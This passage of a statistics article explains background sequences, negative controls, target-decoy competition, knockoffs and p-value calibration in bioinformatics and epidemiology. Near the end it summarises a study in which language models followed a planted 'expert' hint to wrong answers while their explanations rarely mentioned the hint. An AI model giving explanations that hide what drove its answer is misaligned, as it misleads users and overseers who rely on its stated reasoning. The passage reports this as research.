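*BiasAway* (Khan, Riudavets Puig and colleagues, 2020), a free program for making background sequences, extends this to longer words by letting the user keep the counts of words of any length k. Longer words are not always better, because a shuffle that keeps the count of every six-letter word also keeps the count of every six-letter motif, so comparing the original sequences with the shuffled ones cannot show that any of those motifs is enriched.

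Composition can also change along a sequence, for example where a GC-rich stretch meets an AT-rich one, and an ordinary shuffle mixes their bases. BiasAway's sliding-window version shuffles bases only within short windows, which by default are 100 bases long and advance 50 bases at a time.

A more basic weakness of all shuffles is that they replace real DNA with artificial sequence. Copies of one repeat, Alu, make up about 10% of the human genome. A shuffle destroys every copy, so short sequences from Alu will look enriched in any foreground that contains the usual number of copies. The same applies to the regular patterns of protein-coding sequence.

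In *Widespread turnover of a conserved cis-regulatory code across 589 grass species*, Hale, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested 704 plant motifs in unmethylated DNA, which marks genes and their regulatory regions. They found that 514 of the motifs were enriched relative to dinucleotide shuffles in at least one of five species, and 377 in all five. They conclude that grasses share a deeply conserved regulatory code. That may well be right, but enrichment of 73% of the motifs would also be expected if the shuffles lacked some general pattern of unmethylated DNA, and the five species could share that pattern too. A comparison with real DNA of similar composition but no regulatory role would help distinguish these explanations.

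Analysts can avoid artificial sequences by drawing the background from the genome. BiasAway sorts candidate sequences into bins of GC content one percentage point wide, then draws one from the matching bin for each foreground sequence. The method does not match the frequencies of letter pairs. Many promoters lie in CpG islands, stretches where CpG pairs have survived, so motifs containing CG can still look enriched in promoters when compared with ordinary DNA of equal GC content.

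Background sequences also need to match the test sequences in length and position. In the example with random letters, the six-letter word appears in about 25 of 1,000 background sequences that are 200 bases long, and in about 49 of 1,000 that are 400 bases long. Composition also varies with distance from a gene's start, so a promoter and a sequence far from any gene may differ for reasons unrelated to any one transcription factor.

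The background that most closely matches the foreground often comes from the experiment itself. It may be a set of regions where a different protein binds, or an input sample, which goes through the same laboratory steps except the one that selects the protein of interest. Such a background shares many of the foreground's unwanted biases, but it can also hide a true motif that is common in both sets.

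### Three tests on real data

Worsley Hunt and colleagues compared ten backgrounds when they introduced BiasAway. They used 43 human datasets from ChIP-seq, an experiment that pulls out and sequences the DNA a chosen protein is attached to. The regions it identifies are called peaks. For each dataset and background, they measured the enrichment of 166 motifs. They reasoned that a good background should give most motifs scores near zero, in effect a negative control, and put the chosen protein's own motif near the top, in effect a positive control.

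With random genomic sequences as the background, the scores in some datasets were biased towards GC-rich motifs. Using shuffled sequences instead removed this bias. Dinucleotide shuffling worked better than single-base shuffling and put the correct motif in the top five in more than 60% of the datasets. GC-matched genomic sequences performed best overall. BiasAway's GC-matched sequences put the correct motif in the top five more often than those from HOMER, a widely used motif program, by 11 percentage points.

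The comparison has limits because factors often bind together, so a high score for a second motif is not always an error. Worsley Hunt and colleagues also contributed a simple check for any single analysis, which is to plot each motif's enrichment against its GC content. A clear slope means that the background does not match the foreground.

GC matching does not suit every analysis, as an RNA study shows. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing Computational Steps for CLIP-Seq Data Analysis*, used CLIP-seq, the RNA counterpart of ChIP-seq, on Lin28b, a protein that binds RNA at the word GGAG. The most frequent four-letter words in the bound regions of one human cell line were CTGG, GCTG, CCTG, TGGA and TCCT. An analyst who relied on frequency alone would have reported the wrong motif. When peaks from the input sample were used as the background, none of the five was enriched (p =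 1), and GGAG ranked first in all three replicates. The five words are probably common in protein-coding sequence generally.

Liu and colleagues also tried random genomic sequences with matched GC content. This background removed some of the false words, such as CCTG, but it also removed GGAG. Lin28b binds mostly messenger RNA, whose sequence patterns differ from those of the whole genome, so matching GC content did not make the two sets comparable.

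In the third case, Young and colleagues studied the promoters of 314 mouse genes for smell receptors. They counted known motifs in the 200 bases before each gene's start and compared the totals with two backgrounds, the 200 bases before those and 10,000 dinucleotide shuffles. With the relaxed threshold, sites for the O/E family of factors, which earlier experiments had linked to these genes, appeared 653 times. This result hardly depends on the choice of background, since the neighbouring DNA had 198 sites and the shuffled sets had 240 on average, with a maximum of 312.

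The result for the TATA box, a short AT-rich motif near the start of many genes, was less clear. With the standard threshold, the promoters had 391 matches. The 10,000 shuffled sets averaged 311 and none reached 391, but the neighbouring DNA had 494. Both comparisons are correct, but the neighbouring DNA was a misleading background here because GC content rises close to these genes' starts, which makes AT-rich motifs rarer there by chance. A plot of the matches by position showed a distinct peak between 60 and 10 bases before the start, which the count over 200 bases had obscured. The same peak appeared in rats, humans, dogs and cows.

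In one case, a matched background hid a true motif. Experiments on mice lacking the genes for Lhx2 and Emx2 had shown that these two factors help switch on smell receptor genes. Both belong to the homeodomain family, which binds AT-rich sites. Young and colleagues searched for unknown motifs with the program MEME, which found a homeodomain-like motif when the background model was based on all mouse promoters (50% GC). The motif disappeared when they used a model based on the DNA around the receptor genes (36% GC), which seemed more suitable, because AT-rich sequences are common by chance in AT-rich DNA. The model based on all promoters is still no safer in general, since it would make AT-rich motifs stand out in any AT-rich foreground.

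Young and colleagues took two other precautions that apply to most motif searches. First, they kept only one gene from each group of recent duplicates, which reduced the set from 432 to 314. Copies of one ancestral promoter share most of their sequence, so including them all would count the same promoter several times. Second, they masked the O/E sites and TATA boxes and ran every test again. They did this because the motif for Ikaros, a factor not known to control these genes, was significantly enriched in both tests. It resembles the O/E motif, and the real O/E sites were probably producing the matches. After masking, eight motif families passed both enrichment tests and a test of evolutionary conservation after Bonferroni correction, and all eight were homeodomain motifs.

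### Searching for unknown motifs

The risks grow in de novo motif discovery, where the analyst has no list of known motifs and asks a program to find new ones. The program searches an enormous number of possible patterns and reports the best, so the p-value has to account for that search. *Towards a theoretical understanding of false positives in DNA motif finding* derives a formula that links the strength of motifs that arise by chance to the size of the space searched. False motifs from MEME and two other programs fit the formula.

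Most programs judge significance against a mathematical model of random DNA. Simcha, Price and Geman (2012), in *The Limits of De Novo DNA Motif Discovery*, tested such a model by running MEME about 15,000 times on a negative control, the DNA before randomly chosen yeast genes, which should have no motif in common. The background was a sixth-order Markov model, in which the probability of each letter depends on the six before it. MEME reports an E-value, the number of equally strong motifs to expect by chance. Low E-values appeared more often than they should have, so too many chance patterns were counted as significant.

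Simcha and colleagues found that the share of A and T in real DNA varies more from one stretch to the next than a single Markov model allows. They call such models "too null", meaning that the models assume more randomness than ordinary DNA has. They recommend comparing real sequences with other real sequences. Their own method does this and gave roughly accurate false discovery rates on random gene sets.

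They then tested how well discovered motifs predict membership in a gene group. Each of five methods learned a motif from half of a group and used it to tell the other half from unrelated genes. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random member of the group scores higher than a random outsider. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On yeast sequences grouped by the factor that binds them, MEME averaged 0.78 on the training half and 0.54 on the held-out half. No method averaged more than 0.63 on held-out real data.

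Simcha and colleagues used simulated data to show that missing biology was not the main cause. They planted one realistic motif in every sequence of a group. The correct motif would have scored 0.87 on average, but the best method reached only 0.72. Gene groups are often too small for a search to single out the true motif among so many candidates, so a motif may be present even when the search finds nothing.

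Holding out data helps with this kind of error. On yeast genes grouped by activity, motifs that were significant in Simcha and colleagues' test against real DNA averaged 0.72 on the held-out half, and the others averaged 0.53. But if the foreground is GC-rich, the held-out half is too, so this check cannot replace a matched background.

### The same error with gene lists

Biologists use the same hypergeometric test on lists of genes. Given the genes whose activity changed in an experiment, they ask whether a category such as "oxidative metabolism" contains more of them than expected. The background is the gene universe, which is all the genes that could have appeared in the foreground. Many analysts use every gene in the genome, although thousands of genes are inactive or undetectable in any one tissue.

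In one dataset on liver cells, 15,635 of 39,297 annotated genes were active enough to detect. Suppose a category has 300 genes, all of them detected, and an analyst picks 1,000 detected genes at random. About 19 will belong to the category. If the analyst uses all 39,297 genes as the background, the expected number is only about 8, so the random list appears significantly enriched (p < 0.001).

Timmons, Szkop and Gallagher (2015), in *Multiple sources of bias confound functional enrichment analysis of global -omics data*, distinguish three sources of this bias. Each measuring technology covers some kinds of gene better than others, some genes are hard to detect reliably, and every tissue has its own specialised set of active genes. One of their examples is a study of muscle before and after bed rest that reported changes in metabolism and protein pathways, which are prominent in muscle anyway.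 Timmons and colleagues see no point in analysing a tissue "simply to be informed that we are studying that tissue". The reported changes could still be real, since other work had found them in unused muscle, but the enrichment test was poor evidence for them.

This mistake may be widespread, and papers rarely give enough detail to rule it out. *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis* (Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues, 2022) examined 186 articles with 235 enrichment analyses. Of the 197 analyses that tested a gene list against a background, only 8 (4%) described a suitable background. Most of the others described none, so some may have used a suitable one without reporting it. Only 119 of the 221 analyses with a statistical test described a correction for multiple testing. In a larger sample, an analysis's quality was not clearly linked to the journal's rank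 or the article's citations.

Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, call the severity of this problem contentious. It depends on how many genes the experiment detects, and Wijesooriya and colleagues expect it to be milder for modern microarrays, which detect more genes. But in seven datasets that Wijesooriya and colleagues reanalysed, results with the whole genome as background overlapped by only 44% on average with those from the correct background. Bora and colleagues found 207 significant pathways in a leukaemia dataset when they used detected genes as the background, and using all annotated genes added 601 more. In their 100 simulations with random genes, some pathways, including ones related to cancer, were falsely significant every time.

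A correct universe is not enough if the foreground genes were not chosen one by one. MicroRNAs are short RNAs that each reduce the activity of many genes, and researchers often test whether the predicted targets of a few microRNAs share a function. In *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis*, Bleazard, Lamb and Griffiths-Jones (2015) ran the standard test on the targets of randomly selected microRNAs and consistently got significant results. When they used empirical sampling instead of the hypergeometric formula on microRNA lists from 44 published studies, the vast majority showed no significant enrichment. As with Fulcher and colleagues' brain maps, the null model has to randomize what the experiment selected, which here is the microRNAs.

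An agent that follows common practice in this literature is likely to repeat these errors. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step bioinformatics pipelines, and *BixBench3* (2026) gives them computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study. But an agent can complete a pipeline without error and still choose the wrong background. A more direct test would give the agent the two sets of random letters described above, ask which factor controls the foreground genes, and count how often it names one. A second version with a planted motif would serve as the positive control. Programs such as *inMOTIFin* can generate the sequences. In one demonstration of *inMOTIFin*, a discovery tool reliably found long, distinctive motifs and more often missed short or vague ones.

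### What a sound motif report contains

Analysts should explain how they chose the foreground sequences, how long the sequences are and whether any are near-copies of one another. They should also name the background, explain why it suits the question and make the sequences available. They should show that the two sets have similar lengths, GC content and dinucleotide frequencies, which BiasAway can plot. They should report each p-value with the share of sequences in each set that contain the motif, the number of motifs tested and the method used to correct for multiple testing. Most of these items are specific enough for software to check before an agent may report a motif.

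The analyst should repeat the test using a second background with different weaknesses, such as real DNA if the first background was shuffled sequences, and report any disagreement. The analyst should also run the whole search on random foregrounds drawn from the same pool of sequences, as in Simcha and colleagues' negative control, and on sequences with a planted motif. The analyst can also scan with scrambled decoy motifs. Testing a newly discovered motif on held-out sequences shows whether it predicts anything.

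*An Orc1 initiator-specific motif (ISM)-related region limits ORC–ssDNA binding* (Kawakami, Chichibu and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these checks on yeast. The team looked for motifs in regions where the DNA-binding proteins ORC and RPA both occur, and used regions with only one of the two as the background. The strongest motif had the core GGTTCGAACC. With one mismatch allowed, it appeared in 20% of the shared regions and 1.5% of the background regions. A second program found nearly the same motif. In 10,000 dinucleotide shuffles, the motif was never as common as in the real sequences, which gives a p-value of 1/10,001.

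These checks make chance and GC content unlikely explanations, but they don't show what the motif means. Its core closely resembles the B box, a sequence inside transfer RNA genes, and yeast has about 275 of these genes. If many of the shared regions are transfer RNA genes, the motif would be common in them regardless of why the two proteins are there. Listing the genes that contain the matches would show whether this is the case, and a second test could then use other transfer RNA genes as the background.

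## Decoy libraries and outcomes known to have no effect

A program that searches a library for the best match will usually return something, even if the right entry is not there. Laboratories that identify proteins therefore add decoys, false entries that resemble the real ones, and count how many the program picks. Epidemiologists similarly test a study design on drugs that do not cause the illness in question.

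### Target-decoy competition

To identify the proteins in a sample, a laboratory cuts them into short chains called peptides and runs these through a mass spectrometer. The instrument weighs each peptide, breaks it up and weighs the fragments, which gives a list of masses called a spectrum. A search program compares each spectrum with the peptides of about the right mass in a database and keeps the best match. Some of these matches are wrong, for example because the true peptide is missing from the database.

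Target-decoy competition estimates how many are wrong. The version in *A learned score function improves the power of mass spectrometry database search* works roughly as follows:

1. Make a decoy for each real peptide, or target, by shuffling its amino acids. Some programs reverse all but the last one instead, which turns PEPTIDE into DITPEPE.
2. Compare every spectrum with the targets and decoys together, and keep only its best match.
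3. Give each peptide the score of its best spectrum, then compare each target with its own decoy and drop the lower-scoring one.
4. Rank the remaining peptides by score, and count the decoys (D) and targets (T) above a cut-off.
5. Choose the lowest cut-off at which (D + 1)/T does not exceed the desired false discovery rate, and report the targets above it.

With 19 decoys and 2,000 targets above the cut-off, the estimated false discovery rate is (19 + 1)/2,000, or 1%. The laboratory discards the decoys, reports the 2,000 targets, and should expect about 20 of them to be false. The added 1 prevents an estimate of zero, as it does in the permutation p-value. Because of it, even a list with no decoys needs at least 100 targets to pass at 1%.

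This calculation relies on the equal-chance assumption that a false match is at least as likely to be a decoy as a target, whatever its score. A decoy has the same length, mass and amino acids as its target, so a spectrum that belongs to neither should be as likely to match one as the other. The number of decoy matches above the cut-off then roughly equals the number of false target matches.

The third step is there because spectra are not independent. One peptide can produce many spectra, and if one of them matches the wrong target, the others probably will too. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, therefore advise against controlling the false discovery rate for individual spectra.

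Danilova, Voronkova and colleagues (2022), in *Bias in False Discovery Rate Estimation in Mass-Spectrometry-Based Peptide Identification*, argue that even popular methods often violate the assumption. Testing it directly is hard because it requires matches known to be false. Kong and colleagues took spectra that seemed to come from chemically modified peptides and searched them against a database without those modifications. Every match should have been false, yet targets outnumbered decoys by 6 to 1 for one modification and 9 to 1 for another.

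In *Re-investigating the correctness of decoy-based false discovery rate control*, Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024) reanalysed the same data. They pointed out that some spectra contain fragments of two peptides, so a match to an unmodified peptide can also be correct. After allowing for this, they concluded that the data did not provide enough evidence of an inherent fault in the method.

A clearer limitation is that decoys do not account for false matches between real peptides that resemble one another. If a protein in the sample is missing from the database but a nearly identical one is listed, its spectra may match the listed protein. They are much less likely to match a scrambled decoy.

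### When the scoring method can recognise decoys

Most laboratories rescore the matches with a learning algorithm that combines several measures of quality, rather than relying on the search program's own score. The best known is Percolator, which Käll, Canterbury and colleagues introduced in *Semi-supervised learning for peptide identification from shotgun proteomics datasets* (2007). It identified peptides for 17% more spectra than an earlier approach on a standard dataset. *Rescoring Peptide Spectrum Matches* explains that Percolator learns from each dataset separately, using the decoys as examples of wrong matches and the high-scoring targets as examples of correct ones.

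This can make the estimate too low, because the algorithm may learn to recognise decoys instead of wrong matches in general. Suppose that 19 decoys and 2,000 targets are above the cut-off, and about 20 of the targets are false. If the algorithm pushes 10 decoys below the cut-off but leaves the false targets where they are, the estimate falls to (9 + 1)/2,000, or 0.5%, while the true rate is still about 1%. The program will then lower the cut-off until the estimate is back at 1%, which lets in more false targets.

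Percolator uses cross-validation to prevent this, scoring each match with a model trained on other matches. Freestone, Noble and Keich found a flaw in this method. When one peptide produces several spectra, they can be split between the training and test sets. The model is then trained on near-copies of the matches it scores, labelled as target or decoy. Combining several runs of one experiment makes the problem worse. In a small experiment with a known mixture of proteins, Percolator apparently failed to control the false discovery rate, and another program, PeptideProphet, underestimated it substantially.

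The remedy is to use separate examples for training and counting. Freestone, Noble and Keich (2024), in *A semi-supervised framework for diverse multiple hypothesis testing scenarios*, developed a general method for this called RESET. Freestone, Käll and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train a Postprocessor for Tandem Mass Spectrometry Proteomics Database Search*, applied it to Percolator. The repaired version controlled the error rate and typically reported only slightly fewer peptides.

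A person or an AI agent can make the same mistake without any learning algorithm by repeatedly adjusting the quality filters until few decoys remain. The remaining decoys can then no longer be used to estimate how many targets are false.

### Testing the decoys with entrapment

Entrapment is a negative control for the decoy procedure. The tester adds to the database peptides that cannot be in the sample, such as plant peptides when the sample is human, without labeling them. The program makes decoys for the whole enlarged database and reports its discoveries as usual. Any plant peptide it reports is a false discovery. A tester could use hidden test items on an AI agent in the same way.

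The calculation is easy to get wrong because false matches can be human as well as plant. Suppose that the database contains equal numbers of human and plant peptides, and that a program set to a false discovery rate of 1% reports 9,930 human peptides and 70 plant ones. The plant peptides alone make up 0.7% of the list, but if false matches are equally likely to be human or plant, about 70 of the human peptides are false too. The total is then about 140, or 1.4%, which is above the 1% limit.

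Wen and colleagues prove that the first figure is a lower bound and the second, on average, an upper bound. If N_T is the number of reported peptides from the original database, N_E the number of reported entrapment peptides, and r the size of the entrapment database relative to the original one, the bounds are:

lower bound = N_E / (N_T + N_E)

upper bound = N_E × (1 + 1/r) / (N_T + N_E)

The upper bound is often too high, because some of the human peptides are in the sample and cannot be false discoveries. Wen and colleagues therefore introduce a tighter bound, the paired estimate, in which each entrapment peptide is a shuffled copy of one real peptide. It counts every reported entrapment peptide as one false discovery. If that peptide outscored its real partner, the estimate adds one more false discovery when the partner missed the cut-off, or two more when the partner was also reported.

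A program passes if the upper bound is below the rate it claims and fails if the lower bound is above it. Anything else is inconclusive. Wen and colleagues reviewed 17 published entrapment analyses and judged only three to be valid evidence that a program controls its error rate. Eight of the others used a third formula, N_E/(r × N_T), which usually underestimates the error, and four used the lower bound, which can only show that a program fails.

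Wen and colleagues then checked their own estimates on spectra from a known mixture of 18 proteins. They added 636 castor bean peptides to the database for each peptide from the mixture, and treated these as part of the original database. Since the sample contained no castor bean, they could count the false discoveries directly. The paired estimate and the simpler upper bound both agreed closely with that count.

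The results for working software depended on how the instrument had collected the data. In data-dependent acquisition, the instrument selects and breaks up peptides more or less one at a time. For four established programs that search such data (Tide, Sage, MS-GF+ and MSFragger), the paired estimates were close to the claimed rates. In data-independent acquisition, the instrument breaks up many peptides together, which makes the spectra harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues tested three programs for this kind of data at a claimed rate of 1%, two of them on ten datasets and EncyclopeDIA on four.

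| Program | Peptide results | Protein results | Worst protein result (lower bound to paired estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIA-NN | 1 valid, 8 inconclusive, 1 invalid | 3 inconclusive, 7 invalid | 2.0–3.5% |
| Spectronaut | 9 inconclusive, 1 invalid | 10 invalid | 3.0–5.6% |
| EncyclopeDIA | 1 valid, 3 inconclusive | 4 invalid | 6.7–9.1% |

Most of the peptide results were near the claimed 1%, with upper estimates between 0.8% and 1.7%. The exception was single-cell data, with estimates of 2.3–4.7% for DIA-NN and 3.8–7.6% for Spectronaut. On that dataset, DIA-NN reported 48% more peptides than it would have with a cut-off that kept the paired estimate at 1%. An uncorrected error of this kind also distorts comparisons between programs, because the program that accepts more false peptides appears more sensitive.

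Madej and Lam object that it is circular to use shuffled entrapment peptides to test programs that rely on shuffled decoys. Wen and colleagues accept that the objection has some merit, but reply that the lower bound requires only that the entrapment peptides are absent from the sample. The failures in the table are based mainly on that bound. Wen and colleagues also repeated the test for several programs with peptides from *Arabidopsis*, a plant, and found little difference. Neither kind of entrapment peptide solves the problem of real peptides that resemble one another.

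Entrapment can also fail when a search has several stages. Some programs first search a huge database, keep only the proteins that seem to be present, and then search those again. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* (Yi and Fu, 2026) says that the first stage may keep targets and decoys at different rates, which undermines the estimate of the false discovery rate. The first stage may also discard a disproportionate share of the entrapment sequences, so an entrapment test can fail to detect the problem.

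### Decoy motifs

The same method works for DNA motifs. Decoys can be made by shuffling the columns of each motif's matrix, as in *MotifMap*. An analyst can add one decoy for each real motif and run the whole enrichment test on both. If 40 of 800 real motifs and 9 of 800 decoys pass the threshold, the estimated false discovery rate is (9 + 1)/40, or 25%.

Decoys of this kind would have exposed the false result in the earlier example with random letters, because they would have looked just as enriched as the real motif. GGGCGG was about 11 times as frequent in the GC-rich foreground as in the background, and so was every rearrangement of it, such as GGCGGG, since they all consist of the same letters.

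But column shuffling does not always satisfy the equal-chance assumption, partly because CpG pairs are rare in human DNA. The motif TGACTCA contains no CpG, but its rearrangement TCGATCA does and will therefore have fewer chance matches. Decoys like this one make the real motif's matches look more trustworthy than they are. The motif CACGTG does contain a CpG, so rearrangements that lack one have the opposite effect.

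CACGTG also reads the same on both DNA strands, so it has only one chance to match at each position. Most of its rearrangements have two, one on each strand, so they match about twice as often in random DNA. Analysts can avoid both problems by accepting only decoys with the same number of CG pairs and the same symmetry as the original, but this can leave very few decoys for a short motif. For example, GGGCGG has only five other arrangements to begin with, and most of them closely resemble it.

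### Knockoff variables

Barber and Candès (2015), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, extended the idea to regression, where an analyst wants to know which of many variables affect an outcome. They used it to find HIV mutations associated with drug resistance. Emery, Hasam and colleagues (2019) note that protein laboratories had already used competition with decoys for years, and that Barber and Candès supplied a theoretical foundation for a more general setting.

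A knockoff is a decoy for a variable. Shuffling the variable's values among the samples makes a poor decoy when variables are correlated. Suppose that genes A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and only A affects a disease. B will often look important because it resembles A. A shuffled copy of B does not resemble A, so it will rarely look important, and B will score higher than the copy even though neither affects the disease.

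A knockoff of B has the same 0.9 correlation with A that B has, so it is as likely as B to look important by association. More generally, the knockoffs have the same correlations with one another as the originals do, and each knockoff has the same correlation as its original with every other variable. Each knockoff should otherwise resemble its own original as little as possible. The analyst constructs the knockoffs from the variables, without using the outcome.

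The next step is to let the originals and knockoffs compete. Barber and Candès use the lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that keeps most variables out of the model. As the analyst lowers the penalty, the variables enter one by one, usually the most useful first. For each pair, the analyst records W, the penalty at which the first of the two entered. W is positive if the original entered first and negative if the knockoff did. For a desired false discovery rate q, the analyst then finds the smallest threshold t for which

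(1 + number of pairs with W ≤ −t) / (number of pairs with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the variables with W ≥ t. This is the same rule as (D + 1)/T. If 50 originals and 4 knockoffs pass the threshold, the estimate is 5/50, or 10%.

The guarantee holds because a variable with no effect is exchangeable with its knockoff. Swapping the two does not change the probabilities of the possible results, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. Barber and Candès prove this for a linear model with normally distributed errors and more observations than variables. Under those conditions, the rule controls the false discovery rate regardless of how many variables have effects or how strong those effects are.

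Strong correlations between variables reduce the method's power. In the example with genes A and B, if the analyst treats the two genes alike, each knockoff must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its own original. A real effect of A will then make A's knockoff look useful too, and A's score may not exceed its knockoff's by enough for A to be selected.

### Control outcomes and exposures

Knockoffs do not protect against unmeasured confounding. A variable related to the outcome only through an unmeasured third factor can still score higher than its knockoff. Epidemiologists therefore replace the outcome or the exposure with a real one that is subject to the same confounding but has no causal link to the other. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term "negative control" for such a substitute in epidemiology in 2010.

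Suppose older people who had a flu vaccine die less often in winter than those who did not. The vaccine may have protected them, or frail people may have been less likely to get it. A negative-control outcome could be broken bones, which are also more common in frail people but cannot be prevented by the vaccine. If vaccinated people also have fewer broken bones, frailty probably explains some of the difference in deaths. The researcher could also replace the vaccine with a negative-control exposure, such as a routine eye test, and check whether people who attended one die less often, since frail people may miss those appointments too.

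The choice between a negative control outcome and a negative control exposure is partly practical. A case–control study starts from people who have the illness and compares their past exposures with those of people who do not. Bots and colleagues note that researchers can test a different exposure using the same records, but would need a new group of patients to test a different outcome.

A single control of this kind can show that something is wrong without identifying the cause. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, point out that an association with the control outcome may come from measurement error or from how people entered the study, rather than from confounding. Even if confounding is the cause, the main comparison may not have the same problem.

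### Calibrating p-values

Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) use many negative controls at once in *Interpreting observational studies*. They reproduced three published analyses of drug side effects using other medical databases. A cohort study, which followed people who took the drug and people who did not, examined the tuberculosis drug isoniazid and liver injury. A case–control study and a self-controlled study both examined the antidepressant sertraline and bleeding in the stomach or upper gut. The self-controlled study compared periods on and off the drug in the same people.

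They then applied each design to drugs that should have no effect on the outcome. A drug qualified only if its official label did not mention the outcome or anything related, a standard reference book did not list the drug as a cause, and a literature search found no study showing that it was. They obtained estimates for 34 such drugs in the liver study and 46 in each of the bleeding studies. About 5% of the estimates should have had p-values below 0.05, but 50% did with the cohort design and 72% did with each of the other two.

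To correct for this, Schuemie and his co-authors treat the bias in each estimate as a random draw from a normal distribution, whose mean μ and standard deviation σ they calculate from the negative controls. This distribution, combined with ordinary sampling error, gives an empirical null, which describes the estimates to expect from a drug with no effect. If y is the logarithm of a new estimate and s its standard error, the test statistic is

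z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + s²)

When μ and σ are both zero, this is the usual test. A larger sample reduces s but not σ, so more data can't remove the bias.

For isoniazid, the odds ratio (the odds of liver injury with the drug divided by the odds without it) was 4.0, so y is 1.39, with a standard error of about 0.20. The negative controls had a mean bias of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.54. The usual test gives a z of almost 7, while the calibrated z is about 2.5, with a p-value of 0.01. The evidence still supports a link with liver injury, but much less strongly than it first seemed to.

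The link between sertraline and bleeding is not statistically significant after calibration against negative controls. The case–control study found an odds ratio of 2.2, with an ordinary p-value below 0.001. But its negative controls had a mean bias of 0.90 on the log scale, so a typical drug with no effect on bleeding would have an odds ratio of about 2.5. Calibration raised the p-value to 0.71. Six of the control drugs treat ulcers or anaemia, so patients might take them because of bleeding. Leaving them out lowered the typical odds ratio only to about 2.1.

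Schuemie and his co-authors checked the method by leaving out one control drug at a time and calibrating its p-value with the others. In the cohort study, calibration reduced the number of control drugs with p-values below 0.05 from 17 of 34 to 2. In the other two studies, the number fell from 33 of 46 to 5 in one and 3 in the other.

They also extracted effect estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 medical papers, and 82% were statistically significant. If bias across these studies had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, only 38% of the estimates would still be significant after calibration. They therefore claim that at least 54% of the significant findings would not hold up. This claim is less secure than their results for the three designs, because the amount of bias in those papers was assumed rather than measured.

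In a large study, even a small bias can make results statistically significant. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a cohort study from October 2026, tested 22 outcomes that stress should not affect. The typical bias was about 6%, but 10 of the 22 outcomes were significant at a threshold of 0.00625. After calibration, none of the 22 were significant, and neither were any of the eight skin diseases.

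### Do the controls have the same bias?

Calibration helps only if the bias in the main comparison resembles the biases in the controls. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, argue that nobody knows how often this is true. For example, doctors may prescribe a new drug to different patients from those who take older drugs, and most control drugs are old. In their simulations, calibration was too cautious when its assumptions were slightly wrong and could produce too many false positives when they were badly wrong. It also made real effects much harder to detect. They consider its routine use premature.

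Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2016), in *Robust empirical calibration of p-values using observational data*, reply that one of these simulations is unrealistic. The simulation gave the controls a typical odds ratio of 3 with little variation, and they say no researcher would continue with a design that gave such results. Real controls vary widely, so the bias in the main comparison probably lies within their range. But the authors concede that they have no evidence of this for drugs and outcomes outside the set of controls. Leaving out one control at a time shows only that the controls resemble one another.

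They also accept the loss of power, but attribute it to the study design. In a crude comparison of two painkillers, celecoxib and diclofenac, the estimates for the negative controls varied so much that no estimate between 0.6 and 2.1 could be significant after calibration, however large the sample. When they matched patients who were similarly likely to receive each drug, most of the bias disappeared, and calibration hardly changed the p-values. This suggests that negative controls may be most useful for choosing a better design before looking at the main result.

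A later simulation partly supports both sides. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) tested a version of calibration for 95% confidence intervals that also uses artificial positive controls. With an unmeasured confounder, the uncalibrated intervals contained the true effect only 31% of the time. When the controls were suitable, calibration raised this to 79% in one set-up and 91% in another, but it reached only 36% when they were not.

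The negative controls may also be wrong. Schuemie and his co-authors doubted that many of theirs were, but Bots and colleagues cite a later paper by Hauben, Aronson and Ferner that reported evidence that some controls from the same research partnership were misclassified. Bots and colleagues recommend that researchers draw a diagram of the likely causes of the main outcome and of each control, and state in advance which sources of bias they share. In a review of 184 papers with negative controls, however, 43.5% did not specify which type of bias they were addressing, and only 4.3% explained why the control should have the same sources of bias as the main comparison.

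## What a passed negative control does not show

A negative control tests one explanation of a result, which is that the method would have found the same thing in data without the effect. Passing makes that explanation unlikely, but it does not show that the data contain the particular structure the analyst claims, or that the analyst has identified the right cause.

### From "not noise" to a particular claim

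*Surrogate time series*, a guide to null models for measurements over time, uses a recording of the electric field inside a patient's skull during an epileptic seizure as an example. The null hypothesis is that the recording came from a linear random process, where each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise. A program made 99 artificial series with the same values and almost the same frequencies as the recording. A forecasting method predicted the real recording more accurately than any of the artificial ones, which gives a p-value of 1/100.

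Other researchers had described similar recordings as chaotic, meaning that a fixed rule with no randomness generates the irregular pattern. The test does not establish this, because a noisy nonlinear oscillation would have given the same result. Chaos seems unlikely here, since the forecast errors were still more than half the size of the recording's typical fluctuations.

The test can also reject the null hypothesis when the underlying dynamics are linear, so an analyst who then reports nonlinear dynamics can be wrong. The same guide describes a simulated linear series that received one large kick from outside. The test rejected the null hypothesis at the 99% level because the artificial series broke the single spike up into many small ones. In *The power of surrogate data testing with respect to non-stationarity*, Timmer made the size of a linear oscillation slowly rise and fall by 30%.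 The change was hardly visible in a plot, but the test clearly rejected the null hypothesis.

Some null hypotheses are so implausible that rejecting them reveals nothing. A hormone concentration can't be negative, for example, so a model that allows negative values is known to be false without a test. Human DNA is also easy to distinguish from sequences made by shuffling its individual bases. Similarly, an agent that reports nothing on pure noise may still overstate a weak signal.

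*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a study of language models, shows how much the choice of null matters. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result, though their explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction in each model's internal activity that encoded which option the expert had named, and tested whether editing the activity along that direction changed how the explanation began.

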